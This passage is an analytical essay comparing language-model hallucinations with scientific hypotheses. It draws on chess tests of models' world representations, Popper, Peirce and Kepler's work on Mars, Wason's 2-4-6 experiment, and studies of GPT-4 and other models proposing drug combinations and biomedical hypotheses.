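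The wrong birthday is a real date that fits everything else the system has said, so only the record contradicts it. The two white kings violate a rule that holds in every game of chess, which makes them stronger evidence of a faulty model of the world. Similarly, we learn more from a biography in which a man attends his grandson's wedding before his own birth than from one that gets a date wrong.

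Bad chess moves are less informative than illegal ones about whether a language model has a model of the board. Marcus cites ChatGPT's defeat by an Atari 2600, in a match that the engineer Robert Caruso ran on an emulated console in June 2025, according to IBM's *An Atari game from 1979 "wrecked" ChatGPT in chess*. A defeat alone shows only that ChatGPT played worse. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains 100 new positions, each with a single best move. Five people, most of them with strong ratings, each tried about 20 positions and solved between 40 and 75 per cent, even though they could all see the board. The best language model scored below 40 per cent when the test came out in December 2025, which is a weakness at chess but not evidence that it lacks a model of the board.

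An illegal chess move may not show that a language model has lost track of the board. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of every legal move in each position. The models still gave illegal answers between 0.2 and 9.0 per cent of the time, though the researchers say that bad formatting may be responsible for some of these. Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor had the highest rate of illegal answers but solved 32 per cent of the puzzles, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 gave illegal answers 2.5 per cent of the time and solved 12 per cent. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), 14.4 per cent of Claude Opus's answers were not valid chess notation, compared with 0.07 per cent for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. The study counts such answers as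 illegal moves, so a table of illegal moves can combine failures to track the board with failures to write a move in valid notation.

Diagnostic errors are also limited in what they show. An impossible chess position in a system's output is evidence about how the system represented that game at that point. A person playing blindfold may forget where a bishop is and still understand chess and the world in general.

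### When a familiar task changes slightly

Marcus played noughts and crosses against Grok 3, replacing the usual symbols with the letters y and z. He won in four moves, and Grok kept playing after he had three in a row. The change of symbols makes no difference to a player who represents the grid, so the failure suggests that Grok's usual play depended on the familiar symbols. But Marcus reports no comparison with the ordinary version. If Grok 3 also lost at that, the new letters did not cause the failure. He also acknowledges that other models, such as o3, might do better.

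Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran more systematic tests of this kind on six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked each model how good a chess position was for White, in hundredths of a pawn, and then asked again after rotating the board 180 degrees. They used positions without pawns, because only pawns have a fixed direction of movement, so the value should stay almost exactly the same after the rotation.

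All six models failed badly. At best, a model gave values within three pawns of each other, a generous margin, for only 10.6 per cent of 500 pairs of positions. The models often declared the rotated position illegal when it was legal. When they judged positions that were illegal, they rejected between 44.2 and 96.0 per cent of them.

A program can represent the board correctly and still give equivalent positions different values because it evaluates them poorly, so the inconsistent values are weaker evidence than they seem. Hu and colleagues mention earlier studies in which conventional chess programs failed similar checks, even though such programs store the board explicitly. One of them, Stockfish, became much more consistent when it searched more deeply. Poor evaluation is a less convincing explanation when a model calls a legal position illegal, because legality does not depend on who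 is winning. The models may have been judging whether the position looked like one from a real game, and this one did not, because it had no pawns and the kings were in odd places.

Reasoning backwards from a chess position is a larger change. In *RetroChessBench*, Pricope (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra positions and asked it to work out how they had arisen. The rules are the same, but worked explanations of such problems are scarce. Astra gave a wrong final answer in 22 of 24 attempts without tools and in 18 of 24 when it could run code.

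In one problem, Astra had to find a game that reached a given position in exactly 45 single moves. It found a legal game of 47 and declared 45 impossible because a pawn on g6 would block a bishop. In the shorter solution, the bishop passes through g6 before the pawn gets there. Astra had kept track of a whole legal game, so the error did not come from lacking a model of the board. Astra wrongly assumed that what was true of one possible game was true of all of them. Pricope says that the example shows an error in the argument but does not show its internal cause. He also chose most of the 12 problems because models had failed on them, so the failure rate does not show how often models fail at backward chess in general. The problems are hard for people too.

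Some altered tasks are harder as well as different. The GSM-Symbolic test varied the details of school mathematics problems to see whether models still solved them. Pricope notes that a 2026 re-evaluation found flaws in the comparison, including differences in the numbers in the problems. A fall in the score might therefore reflect harder arithmetic rather than dependence on familiar wording. Altered tasks are the sceptic's best behavioural evidence, but only when the alteration does not affect their difficulty.

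### Bullshit or confabulation

Hicks, Humphries and Slater, in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), think it is a mistake to look for a fault behind a language model's false statements. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. On their view, language models are designed to produce text that looks as though a person wrote it, and the same process produces both true and false statements, so both are bullshit. They reject "hallucination" because it suggests that the system misperceived something, and "confabulation" because it suggests that the system normally tries to say what is true.

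Even if language models produce bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech that is indifferent to truth, they may still have a model of the world. Frankfurt's bullshitter is usually well informed. A salesman who says whatever will sell the car may know exactly what is wrong with it. Speakers can be indifferent to whether their statements are true, however much they know.

The charge of indifference to truth fits a base model better than an assistant, whose later training rewards truth at least some of the time. The features that make an assistant decline questions about unfamiliar people also make it less likely to state falsehoods. So an assistant is not wholly indifferent to truth, though familiarity with a person is a poor guide to whether a statement about them is true.

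Neurologists use "confabulation" for the false memories that some patients with brain damage report without any intention to deceive. The patient fills a gap in memory with something plausible and does not notice. The term fits the arbitrary birthdays well, and also the Karpathy error, since a familiar name triggered an answer when the model's memory did not contain the right one. It fits less well when a model has information that it is probably wrong and answers anyway because wrong answers are not penalized. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, it was much closer to Frankfurt's bullshitter than to a patient with a damaged memory. Without that instruction, it declined many questions, which it could do only because it had some information about which questions it was likely to get wrong.

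## How scientists propose and test hypotheses

Most hypotheses that scientists have proposed turned out to be false, and many were as detailed and plausible as a citation invented by a language model. Whether the two kinds of falsehood are comparable depends on where scientists get their hypotheses and what they do with them afterwards.

### Conjecture and refutation

The best-known account of testing is by the philosopher Karl Popper, whose book was published in German in 1935 and in English, as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, in 1959, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Its first chapter, *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, starts with the problem of induction. However many white swans people have seen, the next one may be black. A principle that justified generalizing from observed swans to all swans would itself have to be justified by experience,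 which would require another principle, and so on without end. Popper thought that calling the conclusion merely probable didn't help, because that claim would need a principle too.

Karl Popper rejected the idea that observations justify theories. In his account, a scientist proposes a hypothesis, deduces predictions from it and compares them with experimental results. If a prediction fails, the hypothesis is false. A successful prediction does not show that the hypothesis is true, because a false hypothesis could imply the same prediction. Popper wanted scientists to choose predictions that the current theory does not imply, especially those it contradicts. He later contrasted Einstein's theory of relativity, which astronomers could have refuted by measuring starlight during an eclipse, with astrology, whose followers had collected many confirming horoscopes and biographies.

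Popper called a theory that survives severe tests "corroborated". The term describes only the theory's record so far and doesn't imply that the theory is probably true. The encyclopedia entry *Popper, Karl Raimund (1902–1994)* quotes his summary: "We do not know: we can only guess." This is hard to accept in practice. An engineer prefers a bridge design that has survived decades of tests because she expects it to keep working, but Popper's account gives her no reason to expect that.

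Popper also separated the question of how an idea arises from how to test it. He left the origin of ideas to psychology, and held that "there is no such thing as a logical method of having new ideas". On this view, a hypothesis from a dream is as legitimate as one from years of study, provided somebody tests it. But tests take time and money, and a scientist with a thousand possible hypotheses needs a reason to test one before the others.

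### Where hypotheses come from

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had described such a reason decades earlier, under the name "abduction":

1. Somebody observes a surprising fact.
2. If a certain hypothesis were true, the fact would be expected.
3. Therefore, there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true.

A gardener who finds her lettuces eaten and silvery trails on the soil suspects slugs. She might be wrong, so Peirce treated the conclusion as a hypothesis to test. He also thought that an unlikely hypothesis can be worth trying first if it is easy to test. But the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that the hypothesis already appears in the second step of the inference. Abduction can therefore explain why the gardener should check for slugs, but not how she came to think of them.

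The psychologist Donald Campbell tried to explain that in 1960 with an analogy to evolution. In the process he called blind variation and selective retention, people produce many ideas, test them in thought or in practice, and keep the ones that work. "Blind" means that people cannot tell whether an idea will succeed when they produce it, not that all ideas are equally likely.

Scientists use existing knowledge to guide their guesses. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four American molecular biology laboratories. In *How scientists think*, he counted 99 analogies in 16 laboratory meetings, all but two of them from biology. Researchers who wanted to know what a gene did would often search a database for a similar gene in another organism and suppose that theirs did the same thing. Such a guess is much more likely to be right than one picked at random.

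*The Principle of Blind Variation* defends Campbell by arguing that any such guidance came from earlier trial and error. The database exists because other biologists tried things and recorded what worked. This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, since its defenders can always trace guidance back to an earlier blind search. Treating blindness as a matter of degree is more useful. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, describes each idea by its initial probability, its eventual usefulness and how much the person knew beforehand about that usefulness. For example, somebody who knows the last digit of a three-digit lock has 100 combinations left instead of 1,000, but must still choose among them blindly.

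Herbert Simon, who worked on both psychology and early AI, described discovery as a search guided by heuristics. He and his colleagues wrote BACON, a program that looked for laws in tables of numbers. It tried dividing one quantity by another if they rose together, and multiplying them if one rose as the other fell. The table shows these rules applied to the planets, with distances from the Sun (D) and orbital periods (P) relative to the Earth's.

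| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and the time it takes to complete an orbit (P) rise together, so the program divides them. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies those two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies them and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. This is the astronomer Johannes Kepler's third law. The search takes only three steps because the programmers had already chosen the right two quantities, whereas Kepler had to find out which quantities to compare.

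Simon and the psychologists who followed him described two linked searches, one through possible hypotheses and one through possible experiments. A surprising experimental result gives the scientist a new problem to solve in the search for hypotheses. *Scientific Thinking and Reasoning* quotes Simon and two colleagues as saying that such a search succeeds only after "many halts, turnings, and back-trackings". Kepler, for example, stopped and changed course many times in his work on Mars.

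### Kepler and the orbit of Mars

When Kepler began his work around 1600, astronomers had three rival systems of the planets and could not settle which was true. Tufts University's *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014), a set of course notes, explains that the astronomer Ursus regarded astronomical hypotheses only as devices for calculation. Kepler wanted to find the planets' real paths, and he had Tycho Brahe's observations, the most accurate anyone had made.

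Kepler took his first hypothesis about the orbit of Mars from Ptolemy. In this model, Mars moved on a circle, with the Sun to one side of the centre and a point called the equant on the other. Seen from the equant, the planet would cover equal angles in equal times. Ptolemy had put the centre halfway between the two points, but Kepler thought this arbitrary and used observations to work out its position. He chose oppositions, when the Earth lies between the Sun and Mars, because Mars then appears in the same direction from both. Four oppositions were enough to determine the circle, but only by repeated guessing and checking. *Kepler's "Vicarious Hypothesis"*, on the website Kepler's Discovery, recounts that he went through the procedure at least seventy times.

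Kepler then tested the model against twelve oppositions, and its predictions were never wrong by more than about two minutes of arc (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree). Most astronomers would have stopped there, but Kepler also checked the distance of Mars from the Sun, which he had not used to build the model. He calculated this distance from how far Mars appeared above or below the plane of the Earth's orbit, and found that the model's distances were wrong. When he moved the centre to Ptolemy's halfway point, the distances improved, but the directions were off by up to eight minutes.

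A little algebra shows how a false model could do so well. Let M be the angle that a planet moving at a constant rate would have covered since it was farthest from the Sun. The planet's actual direction from the Sun is approximately

M − 2e sin M + k e² sin 2M,

where angles are in radians and e is the eccentricity of the orbit, about 0.093 for Mars. For the true orbit, k is 5/4. For a circle with an equant, k depends on where the centre is. At the halfway point k is 1, so the error reaches e²/4, or about 7.5 minutes. If the centre is five eighths of the way from the Sun to the equant, k is 5/4 and the error almost disappears. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 26* (2026) finds that this ratio of 5 to 3 fits the directions best, and that Kepler's own value was close to it. He had found the false model that best imitated the true one in direction, and only a different kind of test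 could expose it.

Kepler's circular orbit differed from Tycho's observations by eight minutes of arc, a quarter of the Moon's width. Ptolemy had claimed an accuracy of only ten minutes, so older observations would not have ruled out the circle. Tycho's were accurate to two minutes according to *Kepler's Discovery* and four according to the University of Illinois' *New Astronomy (1609)*, and on either figure eight minutes was too large to be observational error. Kepler wrote that "something among those things we have assumed must be false", and named the circle and the equant as the assumptions that might be false. He said the eight minutes had "led the way to the reformation of all of astronomy".

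To find out which assumption was wrong, Kepler needed more accurate distances for Mars. He first had to correct the orbit of the Earth, because Tycho had made every observation from the moving Earth. He then compared the measured distances with those a circular orbit required. At the sides of its orbit, Mars was closer to the Sun than a circle allowed, so the orbit was not a circle, whether or not the assumption about the equant was correct.

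He derived his next candidate from physics, supposing that a force from the rotating Sun swept the planet around while the planet itself moved towards the Sun and away again. Together these motions gave an egg-shaped path about 0.86 per cent narrower than the circle, but the measured distances implied a narrowing of roughly half that. The egg's errors in direction were also about as large as the circle's but of the opposite sign, so the true path had to lie about midway between them.

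Kepler then found a simple rule that gave the correct distances, but he made a mistake when he turned the rule into a path. The resulting curve bulged at the sides and disagreed with the observations, so he gave up the rule. According to the Linda Hall Library, he tried an ellipse "just as an approximation" and was stunned when the errors vanished. He realized only later that his rejected rule, properly applied, produced the same ellipse.

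Newton later remarked that Kepler had only guessed that the orbit was an ellipse. He was partly right, because observations with errors of a few arcminutes are also consistent with other curves close to an ellipse. According to Tufts University, Kepler needed plausible physics to get from an approximate shape to an exact one. Much of that physics was wrong, which fits well with Popper's view that a hypothesis may have any origin. But without the physics, Kepler might never have tried anything but circles.

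Kepler wrote *Astronomia Nova* (1609) as though he were telling the story of his research, false starts included, but the book is not a reliable record of how the research went. It presents some of the work out of order. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 25* (2026) quotes the historian James Voelkel, who dates the start of the writing to late 1602, long before Kepler found the ellipse.

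### Which assumption to blame

A hypothesis implies a prediction only when combined with other assumptions, such as that the instruments work and the calculation is right. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions must be false, but logic alone doesn't show which. The French physicist Pierre Duhem analysed this difficulty in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the analysis in 1951. Kepler was describing the same difficulty when he wrote that something he had assumed must be false. In the case of the bulging curve, he rejected a correct rule because of an error in his geometry.

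Popper knew of the problem and argued that scientists should decide in advance which results would count against a theory, and should not rescue it with changes that make it harder to test. But scientists often keep a theory that has failed a test, and they are sometimes right to. For some sixty years, calculations from Newton's theory gave only half the observed rate at which the Moon's orbit turns. Nearly everyone kept the theory, and in 1749 Alexis Clairaut found that the error was in the mathematics.

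Thomas Kuhn used this case in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that scientists usually work within a shared framework, or paradigm, and treat its failures as puzzles, so an unsolved puzzle reflects on the scientist and not on the theory. Scientists look for a new framework only when stubborn anomalies accumulate, and even then they keep the old one until they have a replacement. Kuhn's account describes much of science well, but it gives little guidance on when scientists ought to abandon a framework.

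Imre Lakatos tried to supply that guidance in 1970. He distinguished a "hard core" of claims that researchers protect from a "belt" of other assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. By his standard, the adjustments should lead to new predictions that succeed. Le Verrier, for example, kept Newton's law and predicted an unseen planet, Neptune, which astronomers then found. He tried to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit in the same way, but the planet he proposed, Vulcan, did not exist, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity. Nobody could have told from the logic of the two cases whether to change the law or another assumption. Lakatos's standard is easiest to apply in hindsight, because a research programme that is doing badly may still recover.

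### Wason's experiment and its critics

Popper's advice to seek refutations made psychologists curious whether people do so. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons, and Wason told them whether each set fitted the rule. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

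Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A student who suspected "increasing by two" and kept testing triples like 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24 would always be told that they fitted. To discover her mistake, she had to try a triple like 1, 4, 9, which breaks her rule but fits Wason's. Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong and one never announced a rule.

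| | First announcement right | First announcement wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 6 | 22 |
| Average number of sets tried beforehand | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| Sets that conflicted with the student's stated reasons, for each set that agreed | 1.79 | 0.24 |
| Share of sets that broke Wason's rule | 21% | 4% |

In just over half the cases where students were told that their rule was wrong, they then tried another set of numbers that fitted it. Some only reworded the rule. One announced that the middle number was the average of the other two, then that the two differences were equal, and then that the same number was added each time. But ten of the 13 students who announced just one wrong rule gave the correct rule next, so being told they were wrong usually helped. Wason pointed out that in real life no authority tells people that their inferences are wrong.

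Many psychologists took the experiment as proof of a general "confirmation bias". In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) argued that the students were using a sensible strategy in a task designed to make it fail. Klayman and Ha call the strategy positive testing, which means examining cases where the hypothesis predicts that something will happen. A positive test can refute a hypothesis, but it could not do so here because every set of numbers that increases by two also fits the true rule, that the numbers increase.

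Suppose instead that 100 people in a town of 10,000 have a disease, and a doctor's hypothesis picks out 100 people, of whom 60 have it. (The numbers are invented.) If she examines someone she expects to be ill, she has a 40 per cent chance of finding an error. If she examines someone she expects to be healthy, she has to hit on one of the 40 missed cases among 9,900 people, a chance of 0.4 per cent. In general, if the hypothesis picks out about as many cases as there really are, and these make up a fraction p of the total,

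chance that a positive test refutes / chance that a negative test refutes = (1 − p)/p.

When something occurs in fewer than half of cases, positive tests are better at finding errors. Klayman and Ha conclude that people should test the cases most likely to prove them wrong, which may be cases their hypothesis covers. They also describe a version of Wason's task in which the experimenter called sets "DAX" or "MED" instead of right or wrong. People made even fewer negative tests but did much better, because they had two rules to find and ran positive tests of both.

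How people test a hypothesis also seems to depend on whether it is their own. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), students consistently tried to disconfirm hypotheses when they only had to assess them, but used a different strategy when they also had to come up with them.

### Unexpected results in the laboratory

Unlike Wason's students, Dunbar's biologists had colleagues and training in their subject, and they often got unexpected results. In four meetings of one laboratory, Dunbar counted 22 expected and 18 unexpected findings, besides 30 from exploratory experiments. The group discussed the unexpected findings far more, with 176 exchanges compared with 23 for the expected ones. Ten of the unexpected findings contradicted the researchers' hypotheses, and eight of those led to new hypotheses. The researchers ignored some unexpected findings, mainly early in a project when no central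 assumption of the field was at stake.

*Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Dunbar and colleagues, 2004) reports a larger count, of 417 results from three laboratories. Of these, 223 were inconsistent with the scientists' predictions, and the scientists first blamed the method for 196 of them. They followed up 154 of the inconsistent results, often by repeating the experiment or changing the method, and got the inconsistent result again in 84 cases. They then offered theoretical explanations for 51 of the 84, or 61 per cent, compared with 12 per cent of all the inconsistent results at first.

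This is roughly how one should reason about Duhem's problem. Suppose that a hypothesis has a 95 per cent chance of being true, that an experimental method works 70 per cent of the time, and that a prediction fails if either is at fault. After one failure, the chance that the hypothesis is false rises only from 5 to 15 per cent, so it is reasonable to blame the method, provided that someone then checks it. If an independent method also fails, the chance rises to 37 per cent, and after a third such failure it is 66 per cent. These numbers are also invented, but the scientists told Dunbar's team in interviews that they knew how often methods go wrong.

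Colleagues did some of the checking. In one meeting, a researcher drew 11 conclusions from his data about how HIV works, and other members of the laboratory limited, extended, replaced or rejected seven of them. Dunbar found that people working alone have great difficulty thinking of alternatives to their own conclusions. A group can therefore test hypotheses well even if its members, individually, are not much better at it than Wason's students.

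### Four features to compare

A scientific hypothesis differs from a guess mostly in how people treat it, so a comparison with language models has to cover more than whether a statement is true or where it came from.

The first feature is that a scientist treats the hypothesis as a claim to test, even if she is convinced it is right. Kepler called his first model "vicarious", meaning a substitute, and kept using it to calculate directions after he knew it was false.

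Scientists also need a test that the hypothesis could fail, so the result must depend on something other than the hypothesis and the wishes of the person who proposed it. Repeating the calculation behind a prediction of Mars's position may reveal a mistake in the calculation, but it cannot show whether Mars is actually there.

A failure must then change what the person believes or does next, though the person does not have to give up the hypothesis. A biologist can respond by suspecting her method and repeating the experiment, but a student who only restates the same rule in new words has not responded to the failure.

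Finally, other scientists check the work, including some with no stake in the result. Kepler predicted that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun in November 1631. He died a year before the crossing, but Pierre Gassendi observed it from Paris on the predicted day.

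## Whether a false output can serve as a hypothesis

Kepler's egg-shaped orbit for Mars was detailed, plausible and false, and its errors helped him find the ellipse. Language models also produce detailed, plausible falsehoods. Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues argue in *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models* (2025) that a model must not hallucinate facts in scientific work, but that some hallucinations may be useful as new hypotheses to test in the laboratory.

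There is a good case for treating a false output as a hypothesis. Scientists and language models both have to go beyond their data to produce anything new, and both risk error when they do. Most of the candidates either produces are wrong. The value comes from testing them, since a laboratory that finds one working idea among 50 has gained something, wherever the ideas came from. A system that never risked a falsehood would be useless for this purpose. If Popper was right that a hypothesis may have any origin, scientists have no reason to rule out a language model as a source.

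### The same words in two places

Suppose a language model produces the sentence "Mussels moved to still water keep opening and closing with the tides of their home shore for five days." (This claim is made up.) In one case, the model is answering a student who asked how mussels behave in an aquarium. In the other, the sentence is one of 40 ideas that marine biologists requested while planning experiments. The table compares the two cases on the four features of a scientific hypothesis.

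| Feature | In the assistant's answer | On the laboratory's list |
|---|---|---|
| People treat it as a claim to test | The student takes it for an established finding | The biologists take it for a guess |
| It faces a test that it could fail | Nobody plans one | The biologists film the mussels for a week and compare the film with tide tables |
| A failure changes what people do | No failure comes to light, and the student repeats the claim in an essay | The biologists drop the idea or check their equipment |
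| Other people check the work | Perhaps a teacher | Colleagues, referees and other laboratories |

The words are the same, and the computation that produced them could be too, but people use the sentence differently. How they use it also affects whether it is a hallucination in Rathkopf's sense, which depends on how people normally read outputs of that kind. Readers of the list take each entry as something that might be true, so a false entry does not misrepresent anything.

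Some false outputs cannot become hypotheses this way. Suppose the assistant adds that two biologists demonstrated the effect in "Tidal Memory in Mussels", an article that does not exist. Even if mussels do behave as the sentence says, no experiment can make the citation true. An invented citation on the laboratory's list would also do harm, because its biologists might test that idea first, believing it had support. A wrong birth date is a poor hypothesis because looking up the date is easier than testing guesses. The analogy therefore works best for open questions, but many of the hallucinations people complain about concern questions that have already been answered.

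### Drug pairs for breast cancer cells

Abdel-Rehim and colleagues tried the idea in a laboratory. They asked GPT-4 for pairs of affordable drugs that would harm a standard line of breast cancer cells and spare a line of non-cancerous breast cells. At least one drug in each pair had to be a non-cancer drug. GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs that contained no cancer drugs, and the researchers found none of these pairs in the cancer literature. As controls, GPT-4 also chose two pairs of cancer drugs that should work and two pairs of non-cancer drugs that should not.

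The researchers gave each pair a synergy score, which is positive when the two drugs together do more than the better one does alone. The table shows the proposed pairs with positive scores and the two pairs of cancer drugs.

| Pair | First score | Score when retested |
|---|---|---|
| Itraconazole (fungal infections) and atenolol (high blood pressure) | 4.83 | not retested |
| Simvastatin (high cholesterol) and disulfiram (alcoholism) | 3.29 | 4.75 |
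| Dipyridamole (blood clots) and mebendazole (parasites) | 2.49 | 1.10 |
| Control: doxorubicin and cyclophosphamide | 1.02 | not retested |
| Furosemide (fluid retention) and mebendazole | 0.72 | not retested |
| Disulfiram and hydroxychloroquine (malaria) | 0.60 | 1.08 |
| Control: fulvestrant and palbociclib | −2.59 | not retested |

The other seven proposals scored between −1.36 and −4.84. Three of the 12 therefore beat both pairs of cancer drugs, the result the paper emphasises. But one of the control pairs scored lower than nine of the 12 proposals, so the controls did not set a demanding standard. The researchers acknowledge that it might have been wiser to choose the controls themselves.

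They then gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and asked for new pairs, this time allowing the cancer drugs from the controls. Three of its four new pairs had positive scores, between 0.56 and 1.81. The success rate rose from five in 12 to three in four, but the samples are too small to show that GPT-4 had learned from the results. If its underlying success rate were still five in 12, it would get at least three successes in four about one time in five. In a final round, GPT-4 suggested three pairs, including one that had already failed, but the researchers did not test them.

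The trial's main weakness is that it had no random pairs for comparison. Twelve of the 18 drugs in the proposed pairs harmed the cancer cells on their own, and disulfiram, one of the most toxic, appeared in four of the 12 pairs. Pairing the same drugs at random might have worked as well. The trial shows that a language model can propose new, testable candidates and that some of them pass a first test in a dish, but not how much GPT-4's knowledge contributed.

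GPT-4 gave a reason for each pair, and some of the reasons were wrong. One was that cimetidine would help disulfiram by reducing stomach acid, but the drugs were tested on cells in a dish, where there is no stomach acid. Another was that itraconazole would damage the membranes of the cancer cells. Itraconazole damages the membranes of fungi by blocking the production of ergosterol, which mammalian cells do not make. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly whether mammalian cells make ergosterol, it correctly answered no. As with the fruit grids, the model had the relevant information and failed to use it.

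GPT-4 gave this false explanation for the pair with the highest score. For Popper, its falsity would not matter, because the experiment tests the pair and not the reason for choosing it. But reasons matter for deciding what to test first, as Peirce pointed out, and what to try next. A laboratory that believed GPT-4's explanation might waste time following up the result with other drugs that damage fungal membranes.

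### Predicting findings that appeared later

Laboratory experiments are slow, so Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, tested four models on findings published in 2024 or later, after the models' training data ended. They took 2,024 pairs, such as a chemical and a gene, from a database of relations reported in biomedical papers. For each pair, a model had to choose one of two opposite relations, such as a chemical raising or lowering a gene's activity, or no relation.

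In one condition, the models relied on what they had learned in training. In another, they also received relevant papers and database entries from before 2023. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Training only | With earlier papers and database entries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| GPT-4o | 61.8 | 67.0 |

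A program that always gave the most common answer for each kind of pair would be right 41.0 per cent of the time. The smallest model was hardly better than this program, and slightly worse than it when given papers to read. GPT-4o was much better, so it must have had information about biology that bears on findings it had never seen. We learn more about the model from this test than from the drug trial, because the test measures the quality of the guesses before anybody has selected the good ones.

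This task is still easier than proposing a hypothesis, because the researchers had already picked the two things to relate and the model chose from only three answers. "No relation" also meant only that the database did not contain one. All four models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Xiong and colleagues also built a filter that splits the model's reasoning into separate claims and uses a language model to check whether earlier papers or database entries support each one. The hypothesis's groundedness score is the percentage of claims that are supported. On questions about chemicals and genes, GPT-4o-mini was right 61.0 per cent of the time overall, and 72.8 per cent when the groundedness score was above 80 per cent. In a separate test of free-form hypotheses, two experts compared 54 pairs and judged the better-grounded hypothesis more likely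 to be true in 59 per cent of cases.

The filter checks the reasoning against what scientists already know, so it may also reject a correct idea that existing papers do not support. Rathkopf's objection to filtering out everything unlike the training data applies here too, but less strongly, because the filter checks each step of the argument as well as the conclusion, and a new conclusion can rest on known facts.

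### Ratings in place of tests

Many studies of machine-generated hypotheses ask people or other language models to rate the hypotheses instead of testing them. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such study, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They used a language model to extract the research question, background and hypotheses from each of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Then they gave only the question and background to 26 language models. In their example, the question is why borrowers repay loans more reliably when a group is jointly responsible for them. The human hypothesis was that group members watch and pressure one another.

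Each author received five machine hypotheses about the question in their paper and rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt them. In all, 6,749 scientists gave 25,139 sets of ratings. Bao and colleagues used a computer to compare the machine hypotheses with the human ones, which the scientists did not rate this way.

One of these comparisons concerned null hypotheses, which are hypotheses that there is no effect, difference or relation, such as that pressure from other members has no effect on whether borrowers repay. According to the paper's summary, no model spontaneously proposes null hypotheses, but the detailed results show only that every model proposed them less often than scientists, who seldom did. The researchers counted null hypotheses with a program trained on examples written by a language model. It was 99.5 per cent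 accurate on such examples, but it may be less accurate on null hypotheses that avoid obvious phrases such as "no effect".

Bao and colleagues suggest that the models propose few null hypotheses because journals publish few null results, so the training text contains little about what scientists have ruled out. This is plausible, though they did not test it by changing the training data. If they are right, the analogy with blind variation is limited, because selection can only choose among the hypotheses that the models propose. Models that did not reason step by step also produced very similar ideas, so asking several of them would add less variety than one might expect. Models trained to reason covered a wider range.

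The scientists' ratings are an imperfect substitute for tests. Scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, even among ideas they rated equal in quality. One extra point for probability raised their willingness to adopt an idea by 0.31 points, compared with 0.12 for an extra point for novelty. An idea that broke with a field's assumptions would tend to score badly, whether or not it was true.

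Language models are even worse substitutes. Bao and colleagues asked three of them to rate the same hypotheses, and the correlation with the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35 on any measure. The models mostly gave marks slightly above the middle of the scale. A smaller model that the researchers trained on the scientists' ratings did better. For biology, it agreed with the scientists about which of two ideas was better in roughly 62 to 69 per cent of cases. But even a model that imitated the scientists perfectly would predict only what they think of an idea, not what an experiment would show.

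*DN-Hypo-Pipeline* (2026) tries to improve machine hypotheses by guiding them with scientific laws. It reports that language models and human experts both gave the guided ideas higher marks than an idea that a model generated directly. One of its tests compares the best of five guided ideas with a single direct one, which gives the guided ideas five chances to do well. A fairer comparison, using the average of the five, had the same result. But nobody tested whether the ideas were true.

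The case for treating hallucination as useful needs more than a generator and a critic, as a small experiment by a secondary-school student illustrates. Rodríguez Álvarez (2026), in *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect*, compared several ways of generating hypotheses about how to desalinate water and break a parliamentary deadlock. In the simplest, a language model answered directly. In another, it revised its own answer. The full system ran for eight rounds, in which one model speculated, a second criticised its ideas with the help of web searches, and a third condensed the criticism.

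| Method | Share of hypotheses that met the formal criteria | Share rated feasible | Originality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.411 | 0.678 | 0.389 |
| Self-revision | 0.656 | 0.950 | 0.622 |
| Full system with critic | 0.444 | 0.944 | 0.652 |

The formal criteria required a hypothesis to be specific, feasible, logically possible and different from the others. The direct method produced proposals such as pumping seawater with magnetic fields, which would move the water without removing the salt. The critic ruled out ideas of this kind, and the full system then proposed trapping water in crystals that exclude salt. But simple self-revision met the criteria more often, and on the parliamentary problem the full system did worse than a direct answer (0.200 compared with 0.500).

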